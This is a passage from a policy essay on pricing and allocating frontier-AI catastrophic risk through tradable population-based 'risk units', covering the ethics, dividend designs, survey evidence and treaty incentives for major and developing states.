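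The sale may still add risk, depending on what would have happened to the unit otherwise. If the seller's own developers would have used it, or the buyer would have bought a spare unit elsewhere, total risk stays the same. But in the competitive market described earlier, buyers take all 688 spare units, so they cannot replace one that a state withholds. Selling a unit that would have stayed idle therefore adds 8,300 expected deaths. Similarly, drivers who agree to a speed limit accept that others may drive at that speed, but the road is still safer when some drive more slowly.

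The seller therefore needs a reason to add to the danger, and the money might be one. Suppose a good health programme can save a life for $5,000. The $250 million from selling one unit would save 50,000 people, six times the number expected to die from its use. A government that refused to sell might let more people die than it protected.

This is a serious argument, but it depends on how the government spends the money, and a government with very large sums to spend would eventually run out of such cheap ways to save lives. The argument also counts only people alive today. Extinction would prevent all future generations from existing and kill the people the health programme had saved.

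The benefits and the risks also fall on different people. Economists sometimes call a change efficient if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never pay. Heutel and Kelleher (2024), in *The Ethics of Pollution Pricing*, know of no moral philosopher who accepts this as a test of whether a change is desirable. A policy that made the richest people richer at the expense of the poorest could pass, as long as compensation was possible. A sale that saves lives in one country does not compensate people elsewhere for the added danger unless they also receive something.

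### Buying permission to do wrong

Goodin (1994), in *Selling Environmental Indulgences*, objects to any sale of rights to pollute, comparing them to the indulgences that the medieval church sold to sinners who wanted less punishment after death. Beder (1996), in *Market Based Solutions*, summarises an earlier version of the argument. Just as the church could not sell God's forgiveness, a government cannot sell permission to destroy something it does not own. There may be good reasons to allow some pollution, but profit is not one of them. Charging polluters a fee rather than fining them also makes the pollution look officially approved instead of condemned.

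Goodin also questions the idea that, if nature can tolerate a few polluters, society should make sure "all those slots are taken". The same question applies to a market in AI risk where every unused unit is sold.

Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, raised similar concerns in *The New York Times* on 15 December 1997, four days after the Kyoto conference ended. He argued that emissions trading would let rich countries evade their obligations, remove the stigma of polluting and weaken the sense of shared responsibility. An early rebuttal, *The Morality of Trading and Purchasing Pollution Emissions Rights* (1997), defended trading as a responsible way to deal with global warming.

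Caney and Hepburn (2011), in *Carbon trading*, consider objections of this kind and conclude that only those about fair distribution succeed. They would reform carbon markets rather than abolish them. *The Morality of Market Mechanisms to Control Pollution* rejects even the complaint that selling "environmental indulgences" unfairly favours the rich.

The most persuasive reply is that emitting carbon dioxide is not wrong in itself. People do it whenever they breathe, and the harm comes from emitting too much in total. If a cap keeps the total at a safe level, a company that buys a permit is not paying to be excused for wrongdoing.

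That reply is weaker for AI because no amount of catastrophic risk is harmless, and the first unit brings as many expected deaths as the thousandth. Using a unit is justified only if the benefits are large enough and the people at risk have had a fair say, and the developer's payment establishes neither. A treaty should therefore require every project to pass a safety review as well as hold enough units. Otherwise, a reckless weapons project would become legal once its owner bought 25 units.

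The ownership objection is also stronger for AI than for carbon. Dirix and colleagues (2016) describe the carbon version, in which the atmosphere's capacity to absorb emissions is a common good that nobody should turn into private property. People disagree about who owns the atmosphere, but it is much clearer that no government owns the safety of people in other countries.

Payment might also crowd out governments' ethical motives, a worry about prices that Heutel and Kelleher discuss. A health ministry that depends on income from risk units may become less willing to ask whether frontier AI is safe. The treaty could at least keep fees distinct from fines by charging for units within the allowance and treating any use above it as an offence that no payment excuses.

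### Consent through a government

People usually have less choice about large public risks than about private ones such as an unhealthy diet (Shrader-Frechette 1998, *Risk*). *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm 2022) gives the example of Chandler, Arizona, where some residents slashed the tyres of self-driving cars and threw rocks at them in 2018 to protest against experimental trials that they feared made their neighbourhood's streets unsafe. A sale of risk units would put citizens in a similar position if two governments agreed on an experiment without asking them.

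An elected government can bind people who disagree with it. Citizens have to pay taxes they voted against and may have to live near a power station they opposed. This is justified partly because the losing side can try again at the next election. A minority that opposes the sale of risk units has that chance only if the catastrophe does not happen first. This is a good reason to require something stronger than an ordinary decision by ministers, such as a large parliamentary majority or a referendum, and to prefer yearly leases to permanent sales.

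Children cannot consent. Parents and governments make risky choices for them, such as agreeing to an operation, but those choices are supposed to benefit the child. A sale could meet that standard if the money paid for vaccines or schools. It would be much harder to defend if the government spent the money on higher pensions, since children have the most years of life to lose.

Unelected governments are a harder problem. If Benin's rulers did send nuclear waste to the region that opposed them, their signature was no evidence that the people there had agreed. A treaty could bar such governments from selling units, but their citizens would still face the danger from units that other countries sold and would lose any benefit from the proceeds. Negotiators would also have to decide which governments were democratic enough. China holds 170 of the 1,000 units in the example and would presumably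 reject a treaty that stopped its government from selling them.

Even a unanimous referendum in the seller state would leave out almost 98 per cent of the people at risk. Their consent is most needed when the size of the world allowance is decided, and there a share can work as a vote as well as a licence or a claim to payment. If people everywhere had a real say in that decision and knew that developers might use every unit, later sales would be much easier to justify. Sales would not have that justification if governments had accepted the allowance under pressure or without asking their citizens.

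### What the exposure is worth

Jones values an American life at about $10 million, in line with the figures that US agencies use for safety rules. This value adds up what many people would pay to avoid a small risk, and is not a price at which anyone would agree to die. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

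At that value, the cost of one risk unit is

8.3 billion people × 1/1,000,000 × $10 million = $83 billion

The invented market price of $250 million is only 0.3 per cent of this because nobody in the market has to pay for the danger to people in other countries.

The cost falls if the value of a life depends on income. Jones calculates that $10 million is about 180 times the $56,000 that an average American consumed in 2023. Suppose average annual consumption is $8,000 worldwide and $1,500 in the state with 200 million people. Multiplying by 180 gives a value per life of $1.44 million for the world average and $270,000 for that state. The table compares the two methods.

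| | $10 million for every life | 180 times yearly consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one unit to the world | $83 billion | $12 billion |
| Cost of one unit to the seller's 200 million citizens | $2 billion | $54 million |
| Cost to each of these citizens of the state's own 25 units | $250 | $6.75 |
| Cost to each of these citizens of all 688 units sold | $6,880 | $186 |

The government would receive about $31 per citizen by selling its 25 units at the market price. This looks like a good deal if it values lives by income and considers only its own sale, because the added danger to each citizen is then valued at $6.75. But other states can make the same calculation. If they all sell units that would otherwise have gone unused, each citizen receives $31 and bears a risk valued at $186. If the government uses the American value for a life, even its own sale is a loss.

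Defenders of the income-based method say it respects people's own priorities. Someone who consumes $1,500 a year cannot spend what an American spends on safety, and may need food or medicine more. If the government of a poor country spent $10 million to prevent one death, it would have less money for far cheaper ways to save lives.

Critics answer that poor people pay less for safety because they have less money, not because their lives matter less. Heutel and Kelleher cite the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who objects to using private consumer choices to decide public questions. The income-based method also leads to the same conclusion as the Summers memo, since it assigns the lowest monetary value to deaths where people are poorest. In the 1990s, Aubrey Meyer's Global Commons Institute campaigned against economists who valued deaths from climate change in this way.

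Much of the disagreement disappears if the costs are measured in years of a person's own consumption, because a life is then worth 180 years in either country. The income-based figure can help estimate what someone would accept as payment for taking a small risk, but it is a poor guide to how much that person's death matters compared with an American's.

On this measure, a year in which developers used all 1,000 units would cost everyone 18 per cent of a year's consumption (180 × 0.001 = 0.18). The benefits of AI might be worth that much. Jones found in earlier work that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also makes people live longer. But the benefits would have to reach the people who bear the risk. In the state with 200 million people, 18 per cent of a year's consumption is $270 per person. Selling the state's units would bring in $31 per person, so each citizen would need to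 gain another $239 from AI itself to break even.

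## Paying people or paying governments

In the market example, the states other than the United States and China earn about $172 billion a year if buyers compete, or about $14 billion if a single buyer sets the price. The treaty could send this money to national treasuries, divide it equally among people, or put it into a common fund for public goods such as safety research.

If a state receives its units because its citizens could die, the citizens seem to have the first claim on the money. Courts likewise award damages for a factory accident to the victims rather than to their local government. But a citizen cannot build a sewer with a $31 share, or hire an expert to check an American developer's risk estimates. The government of the state with 200 million people could spend 1 per cent of its $6.25 billion on a panel of such experts, at a cost of 31 cents per citizen.

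A government could still collect that money by taxing people after they received it. People would then know what they were giving up and could ask what they got in return. If the sums were small, though, paying everyone and then taxing them would waste much of the money on administration.

### Cap and share

The Irish think tank Feasta devised the closest existing design, cap and share, in 2005. Feasta's *Cap & Share* (2008) sets out a version in which a global trust limits each year's fossil fuel emissions. Every adult receives a certificate for an equal part of the total and can sell it at a bank or post office. The banks resell the certificates to oil, coal and gas companies, which need enough to cover the carbon in the fuel they sell. Fuel would become more expensive, but most people would gain because they use less than average.

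The trust could instead auction permits to the companies and send people the money. Friends of the Earth Ireland says this version follows the example of Alaska's Permanent Fund, which pays residents a dividend from oil money. *Cap and Share* (2023), a later restatement by the EEB, a network of European environmental groups, also has companies pay for permits and suggests dividing the revenue per person. Feasta expects an auction to be slightly cheaper to run, but people could no longer reduce emissions by tearing up their certificates.

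That option, which a dividend would not give people, could be valuable for AI. Eight million people would share each risk unit, so a certificate would be worth about $31, and tearing it up would prevent 0.001 expected deaths. If 45 per cent of people in the state of 200 million objected to frontier AI, they could withhold 11.25 of the state's 25 units even if their government wanted to sell them all.

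Personal carbon trading would involve people more closely. Each adult would receive an equal number of carbon credits and give some up whenever they bought petrol, heating fuel or electricity. Anyone who ran out would buy more from people with credits to spare. The British government studied the idea in 2008 and concluded that it was ahead of its time and would be expensive to run. Personal carbon trading has no good equivalent for AI, because only a few companies create frontier risk, and their customers could not tell how much risk each purchase supported.

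### What people say they would support

*Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies* (Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch, 2025) reports two sets of surveys testing public support for a version of cap and share called the Global Climate Scheme. Under the scheme, companies would buy emission permits at a yearly auction, and every adult in the world would receive an equal payment.

The first set of surveys covered 40,680 people in 20 countries in 2021 and 2022. It asked about a global carbon budget divided into tradable national shares, without specifying how to divide it. In high-income countries, 64 per cent of respondents were in favour, or 84 per cent excluding those who were indifferent. When asked how to divide the budget, a majority in every country supported shares in proportion to population. Shares based on current emissions were the least popular option.

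Support was lower for a global carbon tax that would pay for a basic income, although it should redistribute money in much the same way. In high-income countries, only about half of those with an opinion favoured it. One likely reason is that people answering this question were told how much their own expenses would rise.

The second set, from 2023, covered 5,000 people in the United States and 3,000 across France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom. Respondents read a description of the Global Climate Scheme, including that the average person in their country would lose money, and answered yes or no to whether they supported it. Support was 54 per cent in the United States and 76 per cent in the four European countries.

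People who say they support the scheme might change their minds when faced with real costs, and Fabre and his colleagues looked for signs of this. They asked people whether they would sign a petition, and promised to send the result to the president's or prime minister's office. Support fell to 69 per cent in Europe and did not change significantly in the United States. They also had Americans read six arguments against the scheme and three in favour, which lowered support by 11 percentage points. A real campaign could last for months, and opponents could probably spend more on it.

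*Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries* (Fabre, 2025) repeated the question with 12,001 people in eleven countries. This version more prominently stated the cost of about $90 a month for the average American and €45 for the average German. Acceptance was 55 per cent overall and ranged from 49 per cent in the United States and Russia to 85 per cent in Saudi Arabia. Fabre is the treasurer of an advocacy group, Global Redistribution Advocates, but registered the hypotheses in advance and published the data.

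None of these people had to pay. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) reports another survey, from early 2026, about a smaller sacrifice. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, 73.5 per cent of respondents wanted rich countries to give 0.5 per cent of their GDP to the governments of poor ones, and 59.5 per cent said they would donate 0.5 per cent of their own income.

Support for the aid in that survey was 70.7 per cent when it went directly to people, and little different when it went to governments. Fabre found a much larger difference by offering more options for reducing poverty. Only 18 per cent called unconditional payments to a government a right or best way to reduce poverty, compared with 34 per cent for unconditional cash to every household, 37 per cent for payments that a government had to spend on the poor, and 49 per cent for cash to parents, disabled people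 and the elderly. So voters in buyer states might accept payments to governments if the treaty limited how those governments could spend the money.

An AI scheme might also cost those voters less. The United States would spend about $177 billion a year on units in a competitive market. If developers passed the whole cost on to American customers, the average American would pay about $43 a month, less than half the cost of the Global Climate Scheme. In practice, shareholders and foreign customers would bear some of the cost. But these surveys were about climate change and poverty, and people may care less about compensating strangers for a danger that many of them doubt.

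### What governments do with windfalls

Feasta argues against paying governments partly because of the resource curse, the theory that oil and minerals often leave a country worse off. It cites the political scientist Michael Ross, who found that countries rich in oil and minerals do worse than others on child mortality, nutrition, literacy and school enrolment. One explanation is that rulers with oil money do not need to tax the poor, so they have less reason to raise their incomes.

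Other economists doubt that the resource curse is general. *Natural Resources and Economic Growth* (Havranek, Horvath and Zeynalov, 2016) reviewed 605 estimates from 43 studies. About 40 per cent of papers found that natural resources slow growth, 40 per cent found no effect and 20 per cent found a benefit. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results, the review concluded that the evidence for a curse was weak.

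Even so, a country's economy can grow while its government wastes the windfall. *Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards?* (Caselli and Michaels, 2013) studied Brazilian municipalities that received oil money. Local governments reported spending much more on public services, but services and household incomes improved less than that spending implied, if they improved at all.

Money from risk units would matter less to a state than oil revenue does to a major exporter. If each person in the state with 200 million people consumes $1,500 a year, its $6.25 billion equals about 2 per cent of their total consumption. But if the government collects taxes worth 15 per cent of consumption, the units would raise its revenue by about 14 per cent. A government could use that much money to fund a good health programme or to stay in power despite being unpopular.

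### What direct payments achieve

Alaska has paid its dividend every year since 1982. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu, 2022) found that the dividend had no effect on total employment but raised the share of people in part-time work by 1.8 percentage points.

Larger payments to poor people can help a whole area. In a trial in rural Kenya, Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022) gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* reports that every dollar raised local economic activity by about $2.50, while prices rose by only about 0.1 per cent. Neighbours who received nothing also benefited, because recipients spent much of the money at local businesses.

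An AI dividend would be far smaller than the about $35 a month that the Global Climate Scheme would pay. Dividing $172 billion among the roughly 6.5 billion people outside the United States and China would give each person about $26 a year (one-sixteenth as much), and dividing $14 billion would give each about $2. The state with 200 million people could pay slightly more from its own sales because it has no developers that need units.

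In *Cap and Share*, a chapter on how to pay everyone in the world, Whyte worries that large payments could cause inflation, raise land prices and attract violent criminals. At $26 a year, these problems would be minor, but so would most of the benefits seen in the Kenyan trial.

### The cost of reaching everyone

Whyte describes a 2009 pilot scheme in a remote part of Kenya without mains electricity. The organisers gave each recipient a SIM card and supplied one phone and a solar charger for every ten households. People received a text message and walked up to 8 kilometres to collect their money from a mobile cash machine. Delivery cost 5 per cent, which would be $1.30 on a $26 payment.

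Much of the cost of delivering a payment does not depend on its size. If it cost $1 a year to check each person's identity and send the money, a worldwide scheme would spend $6.5 billion a year on delivery. That is 4 per cent of the larger dividend but almost half of the smaller one. Paying $130 every five years would cost less to deliver than paying $26 every year, although some people would die before they received anything.

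Many people would also be hard to reach. The World Bank's *Global Findex Database 2025* reports that 79 per cent of adults had a bank or mobile-money account in 2024, leaving about 1.3 billion without one. The World Bank also estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity. The poorest people are the most likely to lack both, so a scheme that paid only through existing accounts would miss many of those who most need the money.

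A determined government can pay almost everyone. When Iran raised fuel prices in December 2010, it began paying nearly all its people the equivalent of about $45 a month each, though inflation soon reduced what the money could buy. Iran already had the banks and records needed to do this, but a country in the middle of a civil war would not.

### A common fund

If a single buyer held the price down, a common fund would make more sense than $2 payments. Even $14 billion a year could pay for a lot of inspection and safety research, and everyone would benefit, including people without bank accounts. Feasta describes a climate proposal of this kind, Oliver Tickell's Kyoto2, which would spend about $1 trillion a year from permit auctions on tackling climate change and give individuals no right to a payment. The economists Elinor Ostrom and Robert Costanza supported a compromise in which half the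 revenue would go to people and half to low-carbon projects.

But safety research is an odd form of compensation. Developers arguably ought to pay to make their own products less dangerous anyway, and the research would also reduce the number of units they had to buy. The people at risk would be safer, but they would have given up their payment to cover someone else's costs. A fund would be easier to justify if it paid for things developers do not already owe, such as vaccines or independent experts for small countries. Seller states would also need a majority on its board, because buyers might otherwise direct the money to their own laboratories.

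### Children, false names and blocked payments

Feasta would pay only adults, because young children rarely have good identity documents, which makes fraud easier. About 4.5 billion adults live outside the United States and China, so each would receive about $38 instead of $26. But in a country where half the people are under 18, the payments would average only $19 per person.

Leaving children out makes little sense if the money is meant to compensate people for danger. Feasta suggests that a country could put part of the money children would have received into a fund that parents invest for the children's benefit. An AI treaty could instead save each child's payments until adulthood. At $26 a year, 18 years of payments would come to $468 before interest. A lump sum that size is more useful than small yearly payments, and the delay gives parents little reason to claim a child who doesn't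 exist.

Governments may also add false names to the list. If each name brought in $26 a year from abroad, 10 million false names would earn a government $260 million a year. Feasta would publish draft lists so that people could check they were included, but nobody would have much reason to report a false name that brings foreign money into the country. If each country's total depended on independent population figures instead, false names would reduce the money left for real citizens, who would then have a reason to look for them.

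A government could also refuse to let the payments in. Feasta wants a trust independent of the government to distribute the certificates in each country, and admits that governments would be reluctant to agree. If a government blocked the payments, the treaty could require the money to be held in its citizens' names and paid to those who had fled abroad. The government should not receive this money later, or it could obtain the money by blocking payments. A government that allowed the payments could still take the money through a new tax, so paying people directly protects them only where they can object to such a tax.

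### Whether the payments would loosen the cap

Feasta expects people who receive money every year to support a tighter limit rather than oppose it, because a smaller supply of permits makes each one more valuable. The table tests this for AI by changing the world allowance in the market example, assuming that demand for units stays the same and that the other states still keep 100 for their own developers.

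| World allowance | Yearly payment with competing buyers | Yearly payment with one buyer at $20 million a unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 units | $24 | $2.36 |
| 1,000 units | $26 | $2.12 |
| 600 units | $29 | $1.15 |
| 300 units | $17 | $0.42 |

Feasta is right about the first reductions if buyers compete. Cutting the allowance from 1,000 units to 600 raises the payment slightly, because the price doubles. Below 600 units, the higher price no longer makes up for the lost sales. If a single buyer pays the same low price for every unit, any reduction leaves recipients with less money.

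Recipients would still have good reason to accept a tighter cap. Lowering it from 1,000 units to 300 would reduce each person's yearly chance of death by 700 in a million. If a life is worth 180 years of consumption, someone who consumes $1,500 a year would gain $189 a year from the lower risk and lose only $9 in the competitive market. But people notice a smaller payment more easily than a smaller chance of catastrophe, and politicians could promise to restore the money.

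Whyte expects beneficiaries to resist the gradual end of cap and share for this reason. Alaskans have been protective of their fund, and in a 1999 advisory vote more than 80 per cent of voters opposed using part of its earnings to balance the state budget, even though the proposal would have paid dividends first.

Treasuries would face the same temptation, and a finance minister has more influence over treaty negotiations than someone who receives $26 a year. Either kind of payment would be safer if it did not depend on the same year's sales. Alaska invests its oil money and pays dividends from the returns. An AI fund could do the same, so a tighter allowance would not immediately reduce anyone's payment. But at a return of 4 per cent, a year's sales in the competitive market would add only about $1 to each person's yearly dividend, so the payments would take decades to become substantial.

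## Whether population-based shares would win support for global limits

A treaty with population-based shares would give most governments risk units to sell every year in return for accepting a limit on frontier AI and helping to enforce it. The state with 200 million people and no frontier developer would earn $6.25 billion a year in a competitive market, although it has no frontier work to give up. Such a state could easily accept these terms, but it is less obvious why the United States would pay so much for a promise that requires so little of the state making it.

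### What other states can offer

Governments without frontier developers could make a limit more legitimate by voting for it. In July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres complained that AI companies were running an experiment on society "without a plan and without consent" (UN, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). A treaty that most of the world had approved would answer that complaint. But the United States has recently placed little value on such approval. In February 2026 it voted against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI, although 117 countries voted in favour.

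A promise not to host developers who evade the limit would be valuable, but population-based shares would pay some of the most useful hosts very little to make it. A developer that used 30 units without buying them would save $7.5 billion, and it could offer part of that to a government outside the treaty. Nigeria would have little reason to accept, because it could sell its roughly 29 units for $7.25 billion every year. The United Arab Emirates would earn only $350 million from its 1.4 units, and it already has the energy and data centres that an evader would need.

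The same is true of countries that supply the AI industry. The Netherlands makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, but would receive about 2 units. Chile and the Democratic Republic of Congo together mine more than a third of the world's copper, which data centres need in large amounts. They could threaten to withhold it, though they would lose much of their export income if they did.

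Large populations give countries some influence as markets. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek had the most downloaded mobile app in 140 markets, including India and Brazil, and that Xi Jinping has called on China to help countries in the Global South build their technology. The American government wants the same customers, according to Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025). India could use this rivalry to ask both countries for better terms.

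Some countries could also help the two powers trust each other. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that when great powers cannot verify each other's AI capabilities or promises, technologically capable middle powers can mediate and certify. An Indian or Singaporean inspector might be acceptable in both Texas and Inner Mongolia. This service depends on expertise rather than population, so the treaty would have to compensate these countries for it separately from their population shares.

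### When a state would gain by joining

A government can compare the treaty with having no limit at all. It gains if

income from units + value of greater safety > AI benefits lost through slower progress

In the earlier market example, American developers would use 1,000 units a year without a limit, the point at which another unit would be worth nothing to them. Chinese developers would stop at 400, and other countries would use 100. An allowance of 1,000 units would therefore cut the total of 1,500 by 500. If a life is worth 180 years of consumption, that reduction is worth 9 per cent of a year's consumption to each person.

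The table applies the test to four countries in a competitive market. It assumes that yearly consumption per person is about $1,700 in India, $700 in Nigeria, $22,000 in the Emirates and $5,500 in China, and that developers in the Emirates would use 20 units, so the country would have to buy almost 19. The last two columns give the largest loss of AI benefits each country could accept, as a percentage of yearly consumption.

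| | Income from units, per person | Value of greater safety, per person | Acceptable loss | Acceptable loss if the danger is a tenth as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | $30 | $153 | 10.7% | 2.6% |
| Nigeria | $31 | $63 | 13.5% | 5.4% |
| United Arab Emirates | −$415 | $1,980 | 7.1% | None |
| China | $4 | $495 | 9.1% | 1.0% |

Suppose AI would add one percentage point a year to economic growth without the treaty, and half a point with it. After ten years, consumption would be about 5 per cent lower with the treaty than without it. All four countries would still expect to gain if they believed the danger was as large as the example assumes, but only Nigeria would if they believed it was a tenth as large.

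Money from selling units matters most to a poor government that doubts the danger. In the last column, it accounts for $31 of Nigeria's $38 gain per person. If a single buyer paid only $20 million a unit, Nigeria would receive about $2.50 per person and could accept a loss of at most 1.3 per cent.

India has more to lose than Nigeria from slower AI progress, because it has a large software industry and is attracting far more data centres. The United Arab Emirates would have to buy units and might also lose investment, so its government would join only if it took the danger seriously or received something else in return.

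The test changes if the United States and China will limit development anyway. Nigeria would then be safer, and would lose the same AI benefits, whether or not it signed. It would still gain by joining, because only members could sell units. The Emirates could stay out, avoid paying $415 per person and still get almost all of the safety. To give them a reason to join, the treaty would have to stop non-members from getting advanced chips.

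### What the United States and China would give up

In the example, American developers would use 750 units instead of 1,000, giving up work worth $31 billion a year. The United States would also pay $177 billion for units. In return, Americans would face 500 fewer units of risk. Valuing each life at $10 million, that reduction is worth $1.7 trillion a year to them, so the United States would gain overall.

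But the United States would gain more from a limit without payments than from population shares. If Washington believes the danger is only a tenth as large, the reduction in risk is worth $170 billion to it, less than the $208 billion total cost. If the United States and China agreed on the same limits between themselves and paid nobody, the cost to the United States would fall to $31 billion, so a sceptical American government would sign that deal and reject population shares.

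The payments are justified only if the other states' cooperation prevents risk that the two powers could not prevent alone. If the danger is as large as the example assumes, each unit of risk carries expected American deaths valued at $3.4 billion. The $172 billion that the United States would pay to states other than China is then worthwhile if their support prevents at least 51 units of risk from evasion. At a price of $20 million a unit, the payments would be smaller, and preventing about 4 units would be enough. But the United States might get the same result for less money by paying a few states likely to host evaders and controlling the supply of chips.

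China would lose $31 billion a year from doing less frontier research, about as much as the United States would. It would earn $5 billion from selling 20 units, but it might worry more about its position relative to the United States. Without a limit, American developers would use two and a half times as many units as Chinese developers. In the competitive market, American developers would use five times as many because they can outbid Chinese developers for a scarce supply.

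Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* describes a problem with the AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposed slowdown led by the United States and China. If the deal lets China catch up, Washington will probably reject it, and if it preserves a decisive American lead, Beijing will see it as containment. Population shares do not solve this problem. A cap on how many units each country may buy could help, but the two powers would then be negotiating the cap, the number that mattered most to them, without using population.

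### What developing countries have asked for

Governments of developing countries have mostly asked for access to AI, help building their own capacity, and a say in the rules. Their main joint statements in 2025 and 2026 do not propose a limit on frontier AI development.

The declaration from the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026 is typical. It calls for affordable access to AI, training for workers, and shared research infrastructure (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). Its section on security mentions "industry-led voluntary measures" but not loss of control or extinction. Ninety countries endorsed it, including India, China, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. Nigeria is not among them, though that alone is little evidence of its policy. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the week as strong on investment and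 weaker on binding commitments.

The G77 bloc, which includes India, Nigeria and the Emirates, usually speaks jointly with China at the UN. *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (May 2026) demanded a "strong and effective voice" in setting rules, along with computing resources, models and technology on fair terms. It also rejected any approach that excludes most of the world's population. This is the closest the bloc comes to the principle behind population shares, but it concerns participation rather than permission to create risk.

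Parts of the same statement could support a limit. It calls voluntary approaches insufficient for systemic risks, though the passage is mainly about bias, surveillance and discrimination. But it also warns that restrictions on technology may widen the gap between rich and poor countries, and says rules should "support, rather than constrain" development. A worldwide cap would probably meet the same suspicion as emission limits did at Kyoto.

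In July, delegations from 163 countries met in Geneva for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The G77 and China said AI was "first and foremost, a development issue" and asked for permanent, funded programmes to build capacity. They cited the UN scientific panel's preliminary report, which found that computing power, models and expertise were highly concentrated.

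The chairs' summary in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement: AI's promise for development, the gaps between countries, human rights, and the need for cooperation. None of these is a limit on AI development. South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, says in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that a handful of large economies cannot decide the rules alone, and asks for the benefits to be shared.

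African governments have made similar requests. In the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, adopted in Kigali in April 2025, they proposed a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent. Africa's 180 units would bring in that much in 16 months at the competitive price, but would take almost 17 years at $20 million a unit.

Great powers have paid more attention to catastrophic risk than developing countries have. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) finds growing agreement between the United States and China about cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control, while India and much of the Global South concentrate on access to frontier models. The article also mentions an Emirati framework for frontier risks and a Brazilian AI law, so the division is not complete. But a negotiator seeking developing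 countries' votes would probably do better to offer computing power and money than to begin with the danger.

### Sharing the benefits of AI instead

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, compares three kinds of benefit that AI powers could offer: resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and a share of the money made from AI. AI powers could make any of these conditional on following safety rules.

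Access to AI would be the cheapest benefit for AI companies to provide. In a summary of the report, Clare, Manning and Dennis suggest lower prices in poorer countries. An ordinary $20-a-month subscription costs $240 a year, about eight times what each Nigerian would receive from the sale of risk units. A company would lose little revenue by giving a large discount to people who could not afford the full price. It could also withdraw the service if their government broke the treaty.

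The ability to withdraw access makes the agreement easier to enforce, but it also exposes recipients to coercion. Once hospitals and ministries relied on an American model, Washington could threaten to cut them off over an unrelated dispute. Dennis and colleagues list such coercion among five problems with benefit sharing. They also warn that sharing may be unnecessary if markets spread AI anyway, difficult to agree on, limited by other foreign policy goals, or dangerous if it spreads harmful capabilities.

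Sharing chips and technical knowledge would meet more of the G77's requests, because it would help countries build their own systems. It would also make the limit harder to enforce, since each new developer might later need units. Giving money is less likely to cause that problem and lets recipients choose what to buy, but it gives them no influence over how companies develop AI. Population shares would have the same weakness unless they came with votes.

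Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a project led by the United States to develop AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Members would ban frontier training elsewhere. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and votes, and nine founding countries, including the United States, would together hold 67 per cent. Other countries that stopped frontier training would get cheap, restricted access to the models and promises that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose AI-related trade.

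Forethought would reserve 10 per cent of the equity for all countries that followed the rules, half of it divided equally among countries and half by population. If about 195 countries qualified, the state with 200 million people would receive 0.15 per cent. If the project became worth $10 trillion, that stake would be worth $15 billion, or a little over two years of competitive unit sales. India would receive 0.93 per cent, but it would still need more than 1 per cent of the investment to get a seat on the board.

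Equity in the project has another drawback in a treaty meant to slow AI down: poor countries might support faster development, since their stakes would be worth more if the project succeeded. Forethought admits that the small group of founders it proposes is unjust to most of the world, but thinks a more representative group might not be feasible.

### The fund for protecting the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best precedent for paying countries to join a global limit. It restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer and gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. China and India stayed out at first, partly because they wanted help paying for substitutes.

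In 1990, governments agreed to create a fund under the Montreal Protocol to pay developing countries the extra cost of replacing ozone-depleting chemicals. They gave it $160 million for the first three years and promised another $80 million if China and India joined the protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the fund's committee, and important decisions need majorities from both groups. By 2009 every member of the UN had ratified the protocol.

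The fund helped, but its effect is hard to separate from that of trade restrictions. Members could not trade the controlled chemicals with countries outside the protocol, so those countries risked losing suppliers and customers. The economist Scott Barrett has emphasised these restrictions in explaining why so many countries joined. Companies had also developed affordable substitutes, which made the limits easier to accept.

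Rich countries have contributed only about $5 billion since 1991. The budget for 2024 to 2026 is $965 million, or about $322 million a year, which is little more than the competitive price of a single risk unit. Population shares would transfer more than 500 times as much each year.

The ozone fund was cheaper because it paid countries' compliance costs, regardless of how many people faced the danger. An AI fund on the same principle would give very little to Nigeria, which has no frontier research to stop. It might pay the United Arab Emirates to accept inspections or China to close risky projects. Such a fund could buy more cooperation per dollar, but it could also invite the same abuse as the credits for refrigerant factories.

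Refusing chips to nonmembers could serve the same purpose as the trade restrictions, while members could use existing models and get help with inspections. This combination might persuade the Emirates to join at a much lower cost than buying units from every populous state. It would not compensate people for the remaining danger.

### Whether Plan A offers other states a real agreement

Plan A assumes that the two AI powers can make the important decisions and bring in everyone else later. Astral Codex Ten calls the benefits for other countries "a nice gesture" that "isn't strictly necessary", because those countries cannot do much with AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also gives a reason to expect that few parties are needed. Frontier AI depends on huge data centres and a concentrated chip supply, so international rules can focus on five to ten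 companies.

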